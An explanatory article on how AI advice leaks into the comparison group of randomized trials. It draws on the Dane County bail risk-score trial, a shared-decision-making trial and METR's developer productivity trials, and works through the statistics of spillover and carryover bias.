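# Randomized trials of AI assistants when users carry AI advice into the comparison group

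## How AI advice reaches the comparison group, and what that does to a trial

A randomized trial of an AI assistant measures how much the assistant changes people's work. Researchers randomly assign cases, such as patients, court hearings or programming tasks, to be handled by people with or without the AI. They then compare results, which might be the rate of missed diagnoses, the hours a task takes, or the share of released defendants whom the police arrest again. Hospitals and employers can use such trials to help decide whether to adopt a tool. AI developers and governments also use them, often calling them human uplift studies, to judge how much a new model would help someone do skilled or dangerous work.

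The comparison works only if AI advice doesn't influence the cases handled without AI. The equivalent is usually easy to arrange in a drug trial, because a patient on a placebo doesn't absorb the drug from other patients. But people remember AI advice and share it with colleagues. A doctor who has seen an AI flag the same early sign of infection in ten patients may well look for it in the eleventh, even with the AI off.

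Contamination here means any route by which the effect of the AI reaches cases that people were supposed to handle without it. Some fields use the word more narrowly. *Spatiotemporal effects on dengue incidence based on a large cluster randomized study* uses "contamination" when people in the comparison group receive the intervention itself, and "spillover" when other people's treatment affects them although they never receive it. This distinction is hard to apply to AI, because a doctor who repeats last week's AI advice from memory is using the advice without consulting the AI again.

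### What a randomized trial estimates

A patient has one outcome if her doctor uses the AI and perhaps a different one if the doctor does not. Statisticians call these her potential outcomes and write them Y(1) and Y(0), where Y might be 1 if the doctor makes an error and 0 otherwise. The effect of the AI on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe this difference, because the doctor treats her only one way, but a trial can estimate its average over many patients. If the AI is assigned at random, the two groups are similar on average in age, illness and everything else that preceded the assignment, so the comparison group's average outcome estimates what the AI group's average would have been without AI.

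The unit of randomization is whatever is assigned by chance to one condition or the other. For trials that run inside electronic health records, *Randomized Controlled Trials of Electronic Health Record Interventions* (Pletcher, Flaherman and colleagues, 2020) lists the options as the patient, a single encounter, a clinician, a team, a ward or a clinic. In AI trials, the unit is often not the person who gets the advice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, point out that the physician sees the alert while the researchers measure what happens to the patient. One physician can therefore be responsible for hundreds of units, some with AI and some without.

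Writing only Y(1) and Y(0) assumes that a patient's outcome depends on her own assignment and nobody else's. In principle, it could depend on everyone's assignments. With 20 patients there are 2^20 possible lists of assignments, so each patient would have over a million potential outcomes. The no-interference assumption, which is part of the stable unit treatment value assumption (SUTVA), reduces these to two. The assumption fails when one patient's assignment affects another's outcome, which is called interference.

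*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) considers a judge who sees a computed risk score in only some hearings, and requires that the judge's decision in the present case not be influenced by whether earlier cases were assigned a score. This is a strong requirement to place on a person, and most trials don't address it. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance and found only 51 that dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using the tool.

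### How the AI's effect gets across

One way AI advice reaches the comparison group is through carryover, a form of contamination in which a user takes habits, knowledge or lost skill from AI cases into later cases without AI. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem to solve and randomly assigned some of them an AI assistant. Everyone then answered follow-up questions without it. Less-educated participants who had used the AI still scored 0.171 standard deviations above less-educated participants who had not. The follow-up concerned the same business problem, so this advantage may reflect memory of a good answer more than general skill. Either way, if the same people had gone on to similar problems as their own comparison group, they would have carried some of the AI's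 help with them.

Colleagues can also pass on AI advice. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial in Kenyan primary care. The researchers assigned the AI by clinician because they did not think a clinician who switched between working with and without it could keep the two separate. But clinicians with and without the AI worked in the same clinics, and the researchers could not fully prevent them from discussing their reasoning. A temporary error in the record system also gave some comparison clinicians access to the AI, which affected 45 encounters before staff corrected it.

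Comparison participants can also use chatbots on their own phones. About 13% of the comparison group in the Argentine experiment probably used AI against instructions. If they gained as much as the people who were given the assistant, the measured effect was about 87% of the true one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI helps with chemical and biological weapons, warns that comparison participants may use commercial AI after hours or come across AI text in an ordinary search engine. Some researchers therefore restrict the comparison group to the kind of online resources available in 2023. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who had run such trials, lists comparison participants' easy access to the treatment among the difficulties peculiar to trials of language models.

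Working with AI can also make users worse at working without it, which is called deskilling. Much-discussed measurements of it come from colonoscopy. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which 52 software developers learned something new with or without AI. Those who had AI scored 17% lower on a later test without it, and the lowest scores came from people who had delegated the work to the AI. This shows a failure to gain a skill, and losing an established skill may work differently. The result is also the opposite of the Argentine one. Cruces and colleagues found that participants did well later only when they combined heavy AI use with sustained effort of their own, which may explain the difference. I would not trust anyone to predict before a trial whether using AI will make its users better or worse at working without it.

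The last route involves no learning. Treated cases can take staff time away from the others, which economists call crowding out or negative spillover. Mann (2023), in *Negative Spillover*, gives four conditions for it: the two groups draw on the same pool of resources, some resource in that pool is scarce, the intervention changes how much of that resource patients use, and the resource's availability affects the outcome. Mann's AI example is a trial that assigned intensive-care patients either to the usual detection of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) or to the usual detection plus a machine-learning alarm. Hospital deaths fell by more than half in the group with the extra alarm. Some of that gap could have arisen because nurses and doctors hurried to the alarms and had less time for other patients. Blinding would not prevent this, because the alarm draws attention whether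 or not the staff know which group a patient belongs to.

Mann does not show that this happened, and says so. One possible check is to compare the comparison group's outcomes with those of patients treated before the trial. In a trial of early induction of labour, the investigators expected 3.5% of births in the comparison group to go badly, but 5.4% did. Crowding out could explain the difference, but so could closer recording of events during the trial. An alarm that brings early treatment can also help the comparison group, since it may leave fewer very sick patients on the ward and free staff to care for the rest. Where crowding out does occur, it also harms the comparison patients, who get less than the usual care they were promised.

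### Direct, spillover and full-rollout effects

Vaccine researchers met this problem long before AI, because a vaccinated child can protect the unvaccinated child at the next desk. The statisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran developed definitions for it in 2008. They assume that people fall into groups, and that assignments within a group can affect anyone in it but nobody outside. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* calls this condition partial interference. For AI, a group might be all the cases handled by one clinician or one clinic.

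In the notation that *Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* takes over from them, Yij(ai) is the potential outcome of individual j in group i when ai is the full list of who in that group has the treatment. Now fix the individual's own condition, a = 1 for AI or a = 0 for none, and average over the individuals and over the lists that chance could produce when a share α of the group has AI. Call this average Ȳ(a; α). Three differences follow:

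- The direct effect is Ȳ(1; α) − Ȳ(0; α), the difference between cases with and without AI while the share around them stays at α.
- The spillover effect is Ȳ(0; α) − Ȳ(0; 0), the change in cases without AI that comes from others having it.
- The full-rollout effect is Ȳ(1; 1) − Ȳ(0; 0), the outcome with AI in every case minus the outcome with AI in none.

An ordinary trial that gives AI to half of each clinician's patients measures the direct effect at α = ½, which is how much better off a patient is with AI than without it in a clinic where half the patients get it. A hospital that wants to use the tool for every patient needs the full-rollout effect. The two effects are equal if there is no interference, but otherwise they can differ a great deal.

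### Which way the numbers move

The error rates in this example are invented. Suppose doctors miss a diagnosis in 20% of patients when no AI is in use anywhere, and in 14% when they have AI for every patient. The full-rollout effect is a drop of 6 percentage points. Now suppose a trial gives each doctor AI for half of their patients, and assume for the moment that those patients have the same 14% error rate as under full rollout.

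If the doctors learn from the AI, they also make fewer errors with the half of their patients they treat without it. Suppose this lowers the comparison group's error rate from 20% to 17%. The measured gain is then 3 points, half the true gain of 6. If the doctors instead come to rely on the same AI and lose some of their own skill, the comparison group's error rate might rise to 24%, and the measured gain would be 10 points.

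Suppose an AI raises the error rate from 20% to 23%. Doctors pick up bad habits from it and carry them over to patients in the comparison group, where the error rate rises to 22%. The measured harm is then 1 point instead of 3, which would probably look like no difference in a trial of ordinary size.

| Invented example | No AI anywhere | Comparison group in the trial | AI group | True effect of full rollout | Effect the trial finds |
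|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful AI, doctors learn | 20% | 17% | 14% | 6 points fewer errors | 3 points fewer |
| Helpful AI, doctors lose skill | 20% | 24% | 14% | 6 points fewer errors | 10 points fewer |
| Harmful AI, doctors copy bad habits | 20% | 22% | 23% | 3 points more errors | 1 point more |

In each row, the trial's result is the full-rollout effect minus the spillover effect. A slightly larger spillover would reverse the sign in the last row. If the comparison group's error rate rose to 24%, the harmful AI would appear to reduce errors by 1 point. Several routes can also operate at once. If learning removes 3 points of error and lost skill adds 4, the comparison group's error rate is 21%, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

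Researchers often argue that contamination makes their results conservative. Agweyu and colleagues expect any contamination that remained in the Kenyan clinics to bias results "toward the null", that is, toward finding no difference. This is right when clinicians pick up good ideas from colleagues. But lost skill and crowding out make the comparison group do worse, which exaggerates the benefit of a helpful AI. Even when the bias is toward no difference, it is cautious only for claims of benefit, because it can also hide harm.

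Medicine may offer a real example of spillover that makes a treatment look better than it is. *Visualizing and diagnosing spillover within randomized concurrent controlled trials* examines trials of antimicrobial treatments meant to prevent pneumonia in intensive care. Pneumonia rates were higher and more variable in the comparison groups of these trials than in those of trials testing other kinds of prevention. The paper attributes this to spillover from the treated patients. No single trial could reveal it, because the difference between the two groups looks the same whether the treated patients did well or the others did badly. The evidence is weakened by the fact that patients were not randomly assigned to the different trials, so they may have differed between them.

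So far we have assumed that the AI group's error rate is the same as it would be under full rollout. That assumption can fail too, because people may treat advice they get half the time differently from advice they always get. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that a judge who sees a risk score in only some cases might ignore it altogether in order to decide all cases the same way. The judge's behaviour in such a trial might therefore differ from their behaviour in a court that showed the score in every case.

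Wang and Baiocchi calculate the size of the error for some simple patterns. In one, a person chooses between two options and becomes more likely to follow the AI the more often it appears. Over a long trial, the measured effect on the share of correct decisions then differs from the full-rollout effect by −(1 − p)(2μ − 1)β, where p is the share of cases with AI, μ is how often the AI is right, and β is how much constant exposure raises the chance that the person follows it. In an invented example, the AI is right 80% of the time, and the person would agree with it in 60% of cases without seeing its advice, in 70% on first seeing it, and in 90% after constant use. If agreement doesn't depend on whether the AI is right, correct decisions rise from 56% with no AI to 74% with AI always on, a gain of 18 points. In a trial with AI in half the cases, agreement in the AI cases reaches only about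 80% and correct decisions 68%, so the measured gain is only 12 points. The whole shortfall comes from the AI cases, because the comparison cases are unaffected in this model.

By the same formula, a trial can understate the harm from a bad AI. If the AI is right only 30% of the time, as it might be on some class of hard cases, full rollout lowers accuracy by 12 points, but the trial estimate is a drop of 8. A safety evaluation should catch growing deference to a bad tool, and users have less chance to develop that deference in a mixed trial.

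Alert fatigue works in the opposite direction, because each wrong recommendation makes people less willing to follow later ones. A mixed trial exposes people to fewer wrong recommendations than full rollout would, so they tire less, and the trial overstates the benefit of an AI that is right more than half the time. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, the overstatement is largest for an AI that is right 75% of the time. Limited staff can also lead a trial to overstate the benefit. *Randomized Controlled Trials of Service Interventions* (2024) models treatments that rely on a scarce service, such as time with a nurse, as a queue, and finds that adding participants without adding staff can shrink the effect more than proportionally. An alert that helps when it covers one patient in ten may help much less when it covers all of them.

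The usual remedy is to randomize larger units. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends matching the unit of randomization to how interference spreads, so a trial would assign clinicians if they carry advice between their own patients, and clinics if they share it with colleagues. This reduces precision, because it leaves fewer units and the patients of one clinician tend to resemble each other. A two-stage design, which also randomizes the share of AI users in each group, can measure the spillover effect itself. Crowding out sometimes has a simpler fix, and Mann suggests calibrating a new alarm to go off as often per patient as the system it competes with.

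Trial designers sometimes decide that preventing contamination is not worth the drawbacks. Pletcher and colleagues describe a hospital trial of a standard set of orders for patients with chronic lung disease. The investigators first considered assigning admitting teams, but there were few teams, and they differed from one another and were hard to identify in the records. The investigators then considered assigning individual clinicians, which would have kept each clinician's patients in one condition but reduced the number of units. They settled on assigning each hospital stay separately and planned to deal with any contamination in the analysis.

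## Assignment case by case: a judge with a risk score and clinicians with a decision tool

In the simplest kind of AI trial, people do their usual work, and each case is randomly assigned to be handled with or without the AI's advice. The same person handles both kinds of case, often on the same afternoon, so differences in skill between people can't distort the comparison. Other workplace changes during the trial affect both groups of cases alike. The drawback is the risk of carryover, in which the AI's advice on some cases may influence how people handle the cases without it.

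A court in Wisconsin ran such a trial with essentially one judge, and the researchers published data from its first year. Other researchers have since used those data to argue that the design can't show what would happen if the judge always got the advice.

### The Dane County trial

People held in jail after an arrest in Dane County appear before a court commissioner, usually about two days later. The commissioner, whom most of the research papers call the judge, sets the terms of their release before trial. A signature bond requires only a signed promise to return to court. Cash bail requires a deposit, and people who can't pay it may stay in jail until their case ends. A hearing lasts three to seven minutes.

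The tool is the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score based on nine factors, which mostly concern a person's criminal record but include age. It rates the risk that the person will miss a court date and the risk that they will commit a new crime, each from 1 to 6, and flags an elevated risk of violent crime. Local rules turn these ratings into a recommendation of signature bond or cash bail, which the judge can ignore. This weighted points system is much simpler than a modern AI model, but the judge, like any user of AI advice, receives an algorithm's recommendation and makes the final decision.

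The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. A clerk numbered the cases as they came in. For even-numbered cases, court staff gave the judge a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them. The judge got no printout for odd-numbered cases. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, explain that the assignment method had to work almost instantly, because staff sometimes learned only moments before a hearing who would appear. They considered putting each arrested person permanently in one group, but chose to assign each hearing separately, partly because the developers of the score had treated hearings that way in their own data. If police arrested someone twice, the judge could therefore see a score at one hearing and none at the next.

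Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed the first year of hearings, with a year of follow-up for each. They kept only each arrested person's first case, leaving 1,891 cases on 274 hearing days. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in that paper and in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which compares the judge's decisions with the recommendations.

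| First-year cases | Without the score (943) | With the score (948) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge agreed with the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail where the tool recommended cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Arrested for a new crime | 28.0% | 27.3% |
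| Arrested for a new violent crime | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The judge imposed cash bail about equally often in both groups, but with the printout he was milder where the tool recommended a signature bond and harsher where it recommended cash. His agreement with the recommendations rose by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports that his misclassification rate was unchanged. The recommendations on their own would have done worse than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would not have committed a crime.

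Results from the full trial look much the same. Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report new crimes in 28% of cases with the score and 27% without, and no significant difference in missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Bail decisions did change. Among people with a new-crime score of 5, for example, 45% received signature bonds when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. The researchers offer two tentative explanations for why this did not measurably change outcomes. The score may not have separated high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail itself may have had little influence on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another.

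### What the judge took from one hearing to the next

Neither explanation involves carryover, but the judge described some. Commissioner Jason Hanson, who conducted the great majority of the hearings, told Greiner and colleagues that as he got to know the system, he got better at guessing what the score would have been in cases without one. He said he usually could not be sure, because the staff who calculated the scores had more information and more time to search for it.

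Hanson could easily have learned this from the printout, which listed the facts behind each score. He read those facts, looking first at missed court dates, particularly any in the past two years, and then at whether the person already had a case pending. In odd-numbered hearings he could still look up the state's court records on a computer. He also thought the tool improved his decisions and called it the best he had, so he had good reason to use what he had learned from it.

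Other people in the courtroom could also have carried the advice into cases without a score. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer received copies of the printout, and the judge often encouraged them to frame their arguments around it. Each side usually sent one lawyer for all of a day's hearings, so the same two lawyers usually argued cases with and without a score. The county's pretrial services office, which supervises people after release, followed the recommended level of supervision in cases with a score and used its own judgement in the rest.

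None of this shows how large the carryover was. If Hanson's guesses moved his odd-numbered decisions towards the recommendations, the 5.6-point rise in agreement understates the score's influence on him. Agreement in the cases without a score might then have risen over the months as he learned, but such a trend would be hard to interpret because the county made other changes during the first year. It stopped requiring drug tests of every released defendant and began sending text reminders of court dates to those under supervision.

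### Testing for spillover between cases

Imai and colleagues defend the no-interference assumption partly by analysing only first arrests. This excludes cases in which the judge might remember a person's printout from an earlier hearing, but he could still learn from other people's printouts. They therefore also tested whether the judge decided differently after a day with many scores. The test relies on chance variation in the number of scores per day. With about seven analysed cases a day, one day might have two scores and the next five.

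1. Number the hearing days from 1 to 274 and take only the cases heard on even-numbered days. For each case, calculate the share of cases on the previous hearing day that had a score.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the severity of the judge's decision from whether the case itself had a score and from the previous day's share. Square the coefficient on that share. The result is large if yesterday's scores go along with harsher or milder decisions today.
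3. Replace the real assignments on the odd-numbered days with new coin flips, recalculate everything, and repeat this many times.
4. Count how often the made-up assignments give a result at least as large as the real one.

If earlier scores make no difference, the result from the real assignments should be typical of the results from made-up random assignments. The made-up assignments gave a result at least as large as the real one 71% of the time (p = 0.71), so Imai and colleagues found no significant evidence of spillover.

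The test could have missed substantial spillover. In simulations, it had about an 80% chance of detecting spillover only when the odds of a harsher decision were 2.72 times as high after a day with scores in every case as after a day with none. If the judge imposed cash bail in 25% of cases after a day with no scores, for example, that share would have to rise to about 48% after a day with scores in every case for the test to have that chance of detecting the effect. Imai and colleagues advise caution in reading the result.

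More cases would not solve another problem with the test. It looks for a change in average severity, but the score barely changed average severity even when the judge had the printout, because it made him harsher with some people and milder with others. Whatever he remembered the next day would presumably do the same. A test based on agreement with the recommendations would have had a better chance of detecting carryover.

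### Raji and Liu's model of a judge whose trust changes

Raji and Liu object to the test for another reason. They model a judge who has a default decision for every case, meaning the decision the judge would make without a score. If no score appears, the judge makes the default decision. If a score appears and the recommendation matches the default, nothing changes. If the recommendation differs, the judge follows it with probability J, which Raji and Liu call responsiveness. Earlier work mostly treated responsiveness as a fixed trait of the judge. In their model it depends on what the judge has seen so far, and they give three versions:

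- **Exposure.** J = b + a × (the share of earlier cases that came with a score). Here b is baseline responsiveness and a is how strongly responsiveness reacts to experience. A judge who sees the score all the time builds it into the routine.
- **Capacity.** J = b − a × (the share of earlier cases that came with a high-risk score). The judge can act on only so many warnings. Raji and Liu note that the evidence here is mixed, because overloaded people sometimes lean on an algorithm more.
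- **Low trust.** J = b − a × (the share of earlier cases in which a score appeared and proved wrong). This applies only where people soon learn the truth, as some doctors do. A bail judge usually doesn't, and can't see what a jailed person would have done if released.

In all three versions, the decision in one case depends on whether earlier cases had scores, which violates the no-interference assumption. The test described above would almost certainly not detect this violation, because responsiveness depends on a running average over all the judge's past cases. When a coin flip decides whether each case gets a score, that average soon settles near one half and stays there. Suppose a = 0.4 and the judge has already handled 500 cases. Having scores for all seven of yesterday's cases instead of none raises the running average by 1.4 percentage points and J by less than 0.006. Reordering the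 cases or flipping the coins again leaves the average close to one half, so there are no high-exposure cases to compare with low-exposure ones. Adding cases doesn't help, because each new day counts for less in the average.

This argument assumes that the judge remembers advice for a long time and that old and recent advice have about equal influence. If advice from the last few days mattered most, exposure would vary from week to week, and a test like that of Imai and colleagues could in principle detect the carryover. Nobody has measured how long judges remember such advice.

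### Why assigning whole judges gives a different answer

Raji and Liu compare two ways of running the same trial. A decision to detain counts as 1 and a decision to release as 0. Let ρ be the average recommended decision minus the average default decision, so that ρ = 0.2 means the tool would detain 20 more people in every hundred than the judge would by default. When a score appears, the judge moves from the default to the recommendation with probability J, so the average decision shifts by J × ρ. Without a score, it does not shift. The measured effect is therefore J × ρ, which for a given ρ depends only on the value of J during the trial.

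With case-level assignment, every judge gets a score in half of their cases. In the exposure version J settles at b + a/2, and the trial's estimate is ρ(b + a/2). With judge-level assignment, one judge always gets a score and an identical judge never does. J for the judge with the score is then b + a, and the estimate is ρ(b + a). Subtracting one from the other gives the gap:

ρ(b + a) − ρ(b + a/2) = a·ρ/2

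If b = 0.3, a = 0.4 and ρ = 0.2, the case-level trial gives an effect of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10 extra detentions per hundred cases. The judge-level trial gives 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, which is also the effect of full rollout.

In the capacity version the bias reverses. Let γ be the probability that a score is high-risk. A judge who always uses the score sees twice as many warnings as one who uses it in half of cases, and so follows a smaller share of them. The judge-level estimate is ρ(b − aγ) and the case-level estimate is ρ(b − aγ/2), so the case-level trial overstates the effect by a·ρ·γ/2. The low-trust version gives the same formulas with the tool's error rate θ in place of γ. The table keeps the values of a, b and ρ and adds invented values of γ and θ.

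| Version of the model | J when half the cases have a score | J when all cases have one | Case-level estimate | Judge-level estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Capacity, γ = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Low trust, θ = 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.048 | 0.036 |

A larger effect here means only that the tool changes more decisions. In the exposure version, a case-level trial would therefore understate the harm from a tool that is too harsh.

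We can apply the exposure version of the model to the Dane County figures. The judge disagreed with the recommendation in 30.1% of cases without a score and 24.5% of cases with one, so the score removed about 19% of the disagreements, which means b + a/2 is about 0.19. We can't tell from the data how this divides between b and a. If a is zero, agreement would stay at about 75% under constant use. If b is zero and the whole effect comes from exposure, J would double under constant use and agreement would reach about 81%. Because b can't be negative, J can at most double in this version after a trial with scores in half the cases.

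Raji and Liu also describe a judge with a threshold, to whom no such limit applies. Suppose the judge ignores the score until it has appeared in more than 60% of past cases, and follows every recommendation while it stays above that level. After the first few cases, a trial that provides scores in half the cases would find no effect.

These formulas assume the judge keeps to the default in cases without a score. Raji and Liu mention that a judge might also infer patterns from the scores and apply them to those cases, which is roughly what Hanson described, but they leave this out. If the judge guesses the recommendation and follows it in a share c of the disagreements where no score appears, the case-level estimate falls to ρ(b + a/2 − c). With c = 0.1 and the earlier numbers, the estimate would be 0.08, while the full-rollout effect is 0.14.

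Assigning the tool by judge would not have helped in Dane County, where one commissioner heard nearly all the cases. The formulas assume identical judges, but real judges differ, and a trial needs many of them to average out the differences. A trial with only two could not separate the tool's effect from the difference between the judges.

### How much evidence there is for the bias

Raji and Liu simulated this bias rather than observing it in the trial. They divided the real cases among two or three imaginary judges, treated the real judge's decisions as the defaults, and let the imaginary judges respond to scores according to the model. Changing how the scores were spread among the judges could change the estimated effect on decisions up to tenfold for non-white women, who made up 154 of the 1,891 cases, but hardly changed it for white men. Effects on whether decisions proved correct typically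 moved about a tenth as much as effects on the decisions themselves. Raji and Liu call the simulations semi-synthetic and say that they illustrate the model and are not a basis for statistical conclusions. Because the simulated judges were assumed to react to exposure, the simulations were bound to produce a bias, and its size depends on how responsive the judges were assumed to be.

They also looked for signs of the exposure effect in the judge's real decisions. On days when a larger share of cases had scores, he agreed with the tool more often in cases with scores (a correlation of 0.26) and less often in cases without (−0.18). They describe this as far from conclusive. The daily averages are also odd, since agreement was 70.1% for cases with a score and 65.9% for cases without, yet 71.2% for all cases together. Days with no cases of a given kind may have been counted as days of zero agreement.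 That alone would produce correlations with these signs.

The model is plausible, but the size of the effect in practice is unknown. I would still take it seriously when planning a trial, because the usual check for spillover can't rule it out.

### Clinicians whose conversations researchers recorded

A medical trial provides more direct evidence about the comparison cases. It tested a tool without AI that helps clinicians and patients decide together about treatment for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder that raises the risk of stroke. Chance decided at each consultation whether the clinician would use the tool, so the same clinicians also provided the usual care. In a secondary analysis, the SDM4AFib Trial Investigators (2022), in *Encounter-based randomization did not result in contamination in a shared decision-making trial*, examined recordings of 830 of the 922 consultations,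 including 411 in the usual-care group. They looked for three kinds of contamination:

- **Tool contamination**, meaning that the tool itself was present in a usual-care consultation. Clinicians used it in 9 of the 411, or 2.2%.
- **Functional contamination**, meaning that clinicians recreated parts of the tool without having it in front of them. They discussed at least one issue that matters to patients in 377 usual-care consultations (92%) and the risk of stroke in 214 (52%).
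- **Learned contamination**, meaning that clinicians got better at sharing decisions. The investigators measured this with OPTION-12, a scale on which observers rate how far a clinician involves the patient.

Many clinicians probably raised these issues before they used the tool, so the 92% does not by itself show that they learned to do so from it. The investigators therefore checked whether the content of usual-care consultations, or the OPTION-12 score, changed with the number of times the clinician had used the tool. They found no significant relationship and concluded that there was no evidence of contamination.

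Checking for a trend across a clinician's uses of the tool is a good method, and trials of AI could copy it. But if a clinician learns everything useful from the first use, later uses add nothing and the check may find no trend. Finding out whether that happened would require clinicians who never had the tool, and a trial that assigns the tool by consultation has none.

How far the result applies to AI depends on the kind of contamination. The low rate of tool contamination shows that staff can keep a tool out of the wrong consultations when they control access to it. They can control access to an AI inside a hospital's record system in a similar way, but clinicians can open a general chatbot on their own phones.

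The result on functional contamination is encouraging for trials of AI assistants. Clinicians showed no sign of copying the decision aid more as they used it more, even though it presents much the same topics to every patient and so should be easy to memorise. AI advice usually varies from patient to patient, which makes it harder to reproduce from memory. But people can learn the pattern behind varied advice when it is simple, as Hanson apparently did with a score built from nine factors. A model that reads scans may be much harder to imitate, although a doctor could still learn from it where to look.

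The OPTION-12 result is the least informative about AI because it concerns how clinicians talk with patients, whereas an AI that suggests diagnoses could change how well they judge a case, for better or worse. Clinicians using a tool that structures a conversation still do the talking themselves, so they have less to unlearn.

The study also provides no evidence for or against Raji and Liu's argument, because the bias they describe arises in the cases with advice, and the investigators looked for contamination only in usual care. A trial could pass all three of the investigators' checks and still give a hospital a wrong estimate of the effect of constant use.

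### What this design can establish about safety

Case-level assignment works well for detecting differences between single decisions while people use a tool part of the time. In Dane County, it showed that the printout made the judge harsher with people who had high scores, and that new crimes were about as common after hearings with a score as after hearings without one. This is useful evidence for a county worried that a flawed score might lead to many releases followed by crimes, and it comes from one judge in one courtroom over the same months.

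The trial could not detect a shift that affected every hearing equally, so it does not show that the tool left the judge's work as a whole unchanged. The judge also had the tool only half the time, which kept him in practice at deciding alone. The trial therefore could not show how he would decide after years of always having the tool.

If only about 5% of arrested people respond to bail decisions, as estimated, even a judge who followed every recommendation could not have changed the rates of new crimes and missed court dates by more than about 5 percentage points. This limit doesn't apply to unnecessary cash bail, which depends directly on the judge's decision, or to a hospital where a wrong decision can kill the patient.

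Giving the judge a score in 95% of cases would bring such a trial closer to constant use. J in the exposure version would be b + 0.95a, and with the earlier numbers the estimate would be 0.136, close to the full-rollout effect of 0.14. The other 5% of cases could be used to measure how well the judge decides alone after relying on the tool most of the time. However, the trial would need about five times as many cases as one split in half to be equally precise, and any carryover into the cases without a score would probably be stronger.

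Dane County moved straight from the trial to general use of the risk score. The Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019) announced that scores would be available at first hearings for defendants in custody from January 3, 2020. The final report on the trial came out four years later.

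## Software developers assigned task by task to work with or without AI

Programmers often work through lists of separate tasks, so researchers can randomly decide for each task whether they may use AI, much as Dane County did for each hearing. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run two such trials. In the first, experienced developers took longer when they could use AI. In the second, so many developers avoided working without AI that METR called the results unreliable.

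### The early-2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who regularly contribute to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the average project had over a million lines of code. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

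Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and tried to split long ones into pieces of two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it, and then a simulated coin flip decided which condition the task went into. Several earlier studies had counted finished pieces of work or lines of code, but AI can raise both counts without making anyone more productive, for example by writing wordier code. Defining each task before the coin flip avoids most of this problem, although a developer can still do the same task more or less thoroughly.

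On "AI allowed" tasks, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other tasks, they could use search engines but had to avoid all generative AI, including autocomplete based on a language model. The researchers used an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares tasks by assigned condition regardless of what the developer actually did.

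In the screen recordings that METR labelled in detail, developers used no AI on 16.4% of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it on 3 of 54 tasks where it was not. Permission therefore raised AI use by about 78 percentage points. If AI changes the time a task takes only when someone uses it, and by the same proportion on every task, a 19% effect of permission implies an effect of about 25% from using it.

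Developers reported how long they worked before submitting the finished code for another developer to review, and how long they then spent on any changes the reviewer asked for. They did not count time spent waiting for the review. On the tasks with usable recordings, the slowdown was 25% by recording length and 24% by self-report, so misreported time does not explain the result.

Developers finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19% longer with AI allowed (95% confidence interval, +2% to +39%). The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economists had predicted a 39% cut and machine-learning experts a 38% cut. The developers' mistaken belief may explain why they kept using a tool that slowed them down, even though they were free to ignore it.

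### What a trial gains by comparing developers with themselves

Some developers are simply faster than others. Write the logarithm of the time that developer i takes on task j as

log Tij = ui + τ·AIij + eij

where ui is the developer's usual pace, AIij is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 otherwise, τ is the effect of AI, and eij is whatever makes this task quicker or slower than the developer's others. Subtract a developer's average without AI from their average with it, and ui disappears. If the trial assigned AI by developer instead, ui would stay in the comparison.

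Suppose 16 developers do 16 tasks each, half of all tasks with AI. As invented figures, let the standard deviation on the log scale be 0.3 between developers and 0.6 between tasks of one developer. Task-by-task assignment then gives a standard error of √(0.36/128 + 0.36/128) = 0.075. If eight developers always have AI and eight never do, the standard error is √(2 × (0.09 + 0.36/16)/8) = 0.168. When AI has no effect, a typical 95% interval runs from −14% to +16% in the first trial and from −28% to +39% in the second. The second trial would need about 80 developers to be as precise as the first.

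METR's actual analysis relied on the forecasts as well. It fitted

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log(forecast time without AI) + ε

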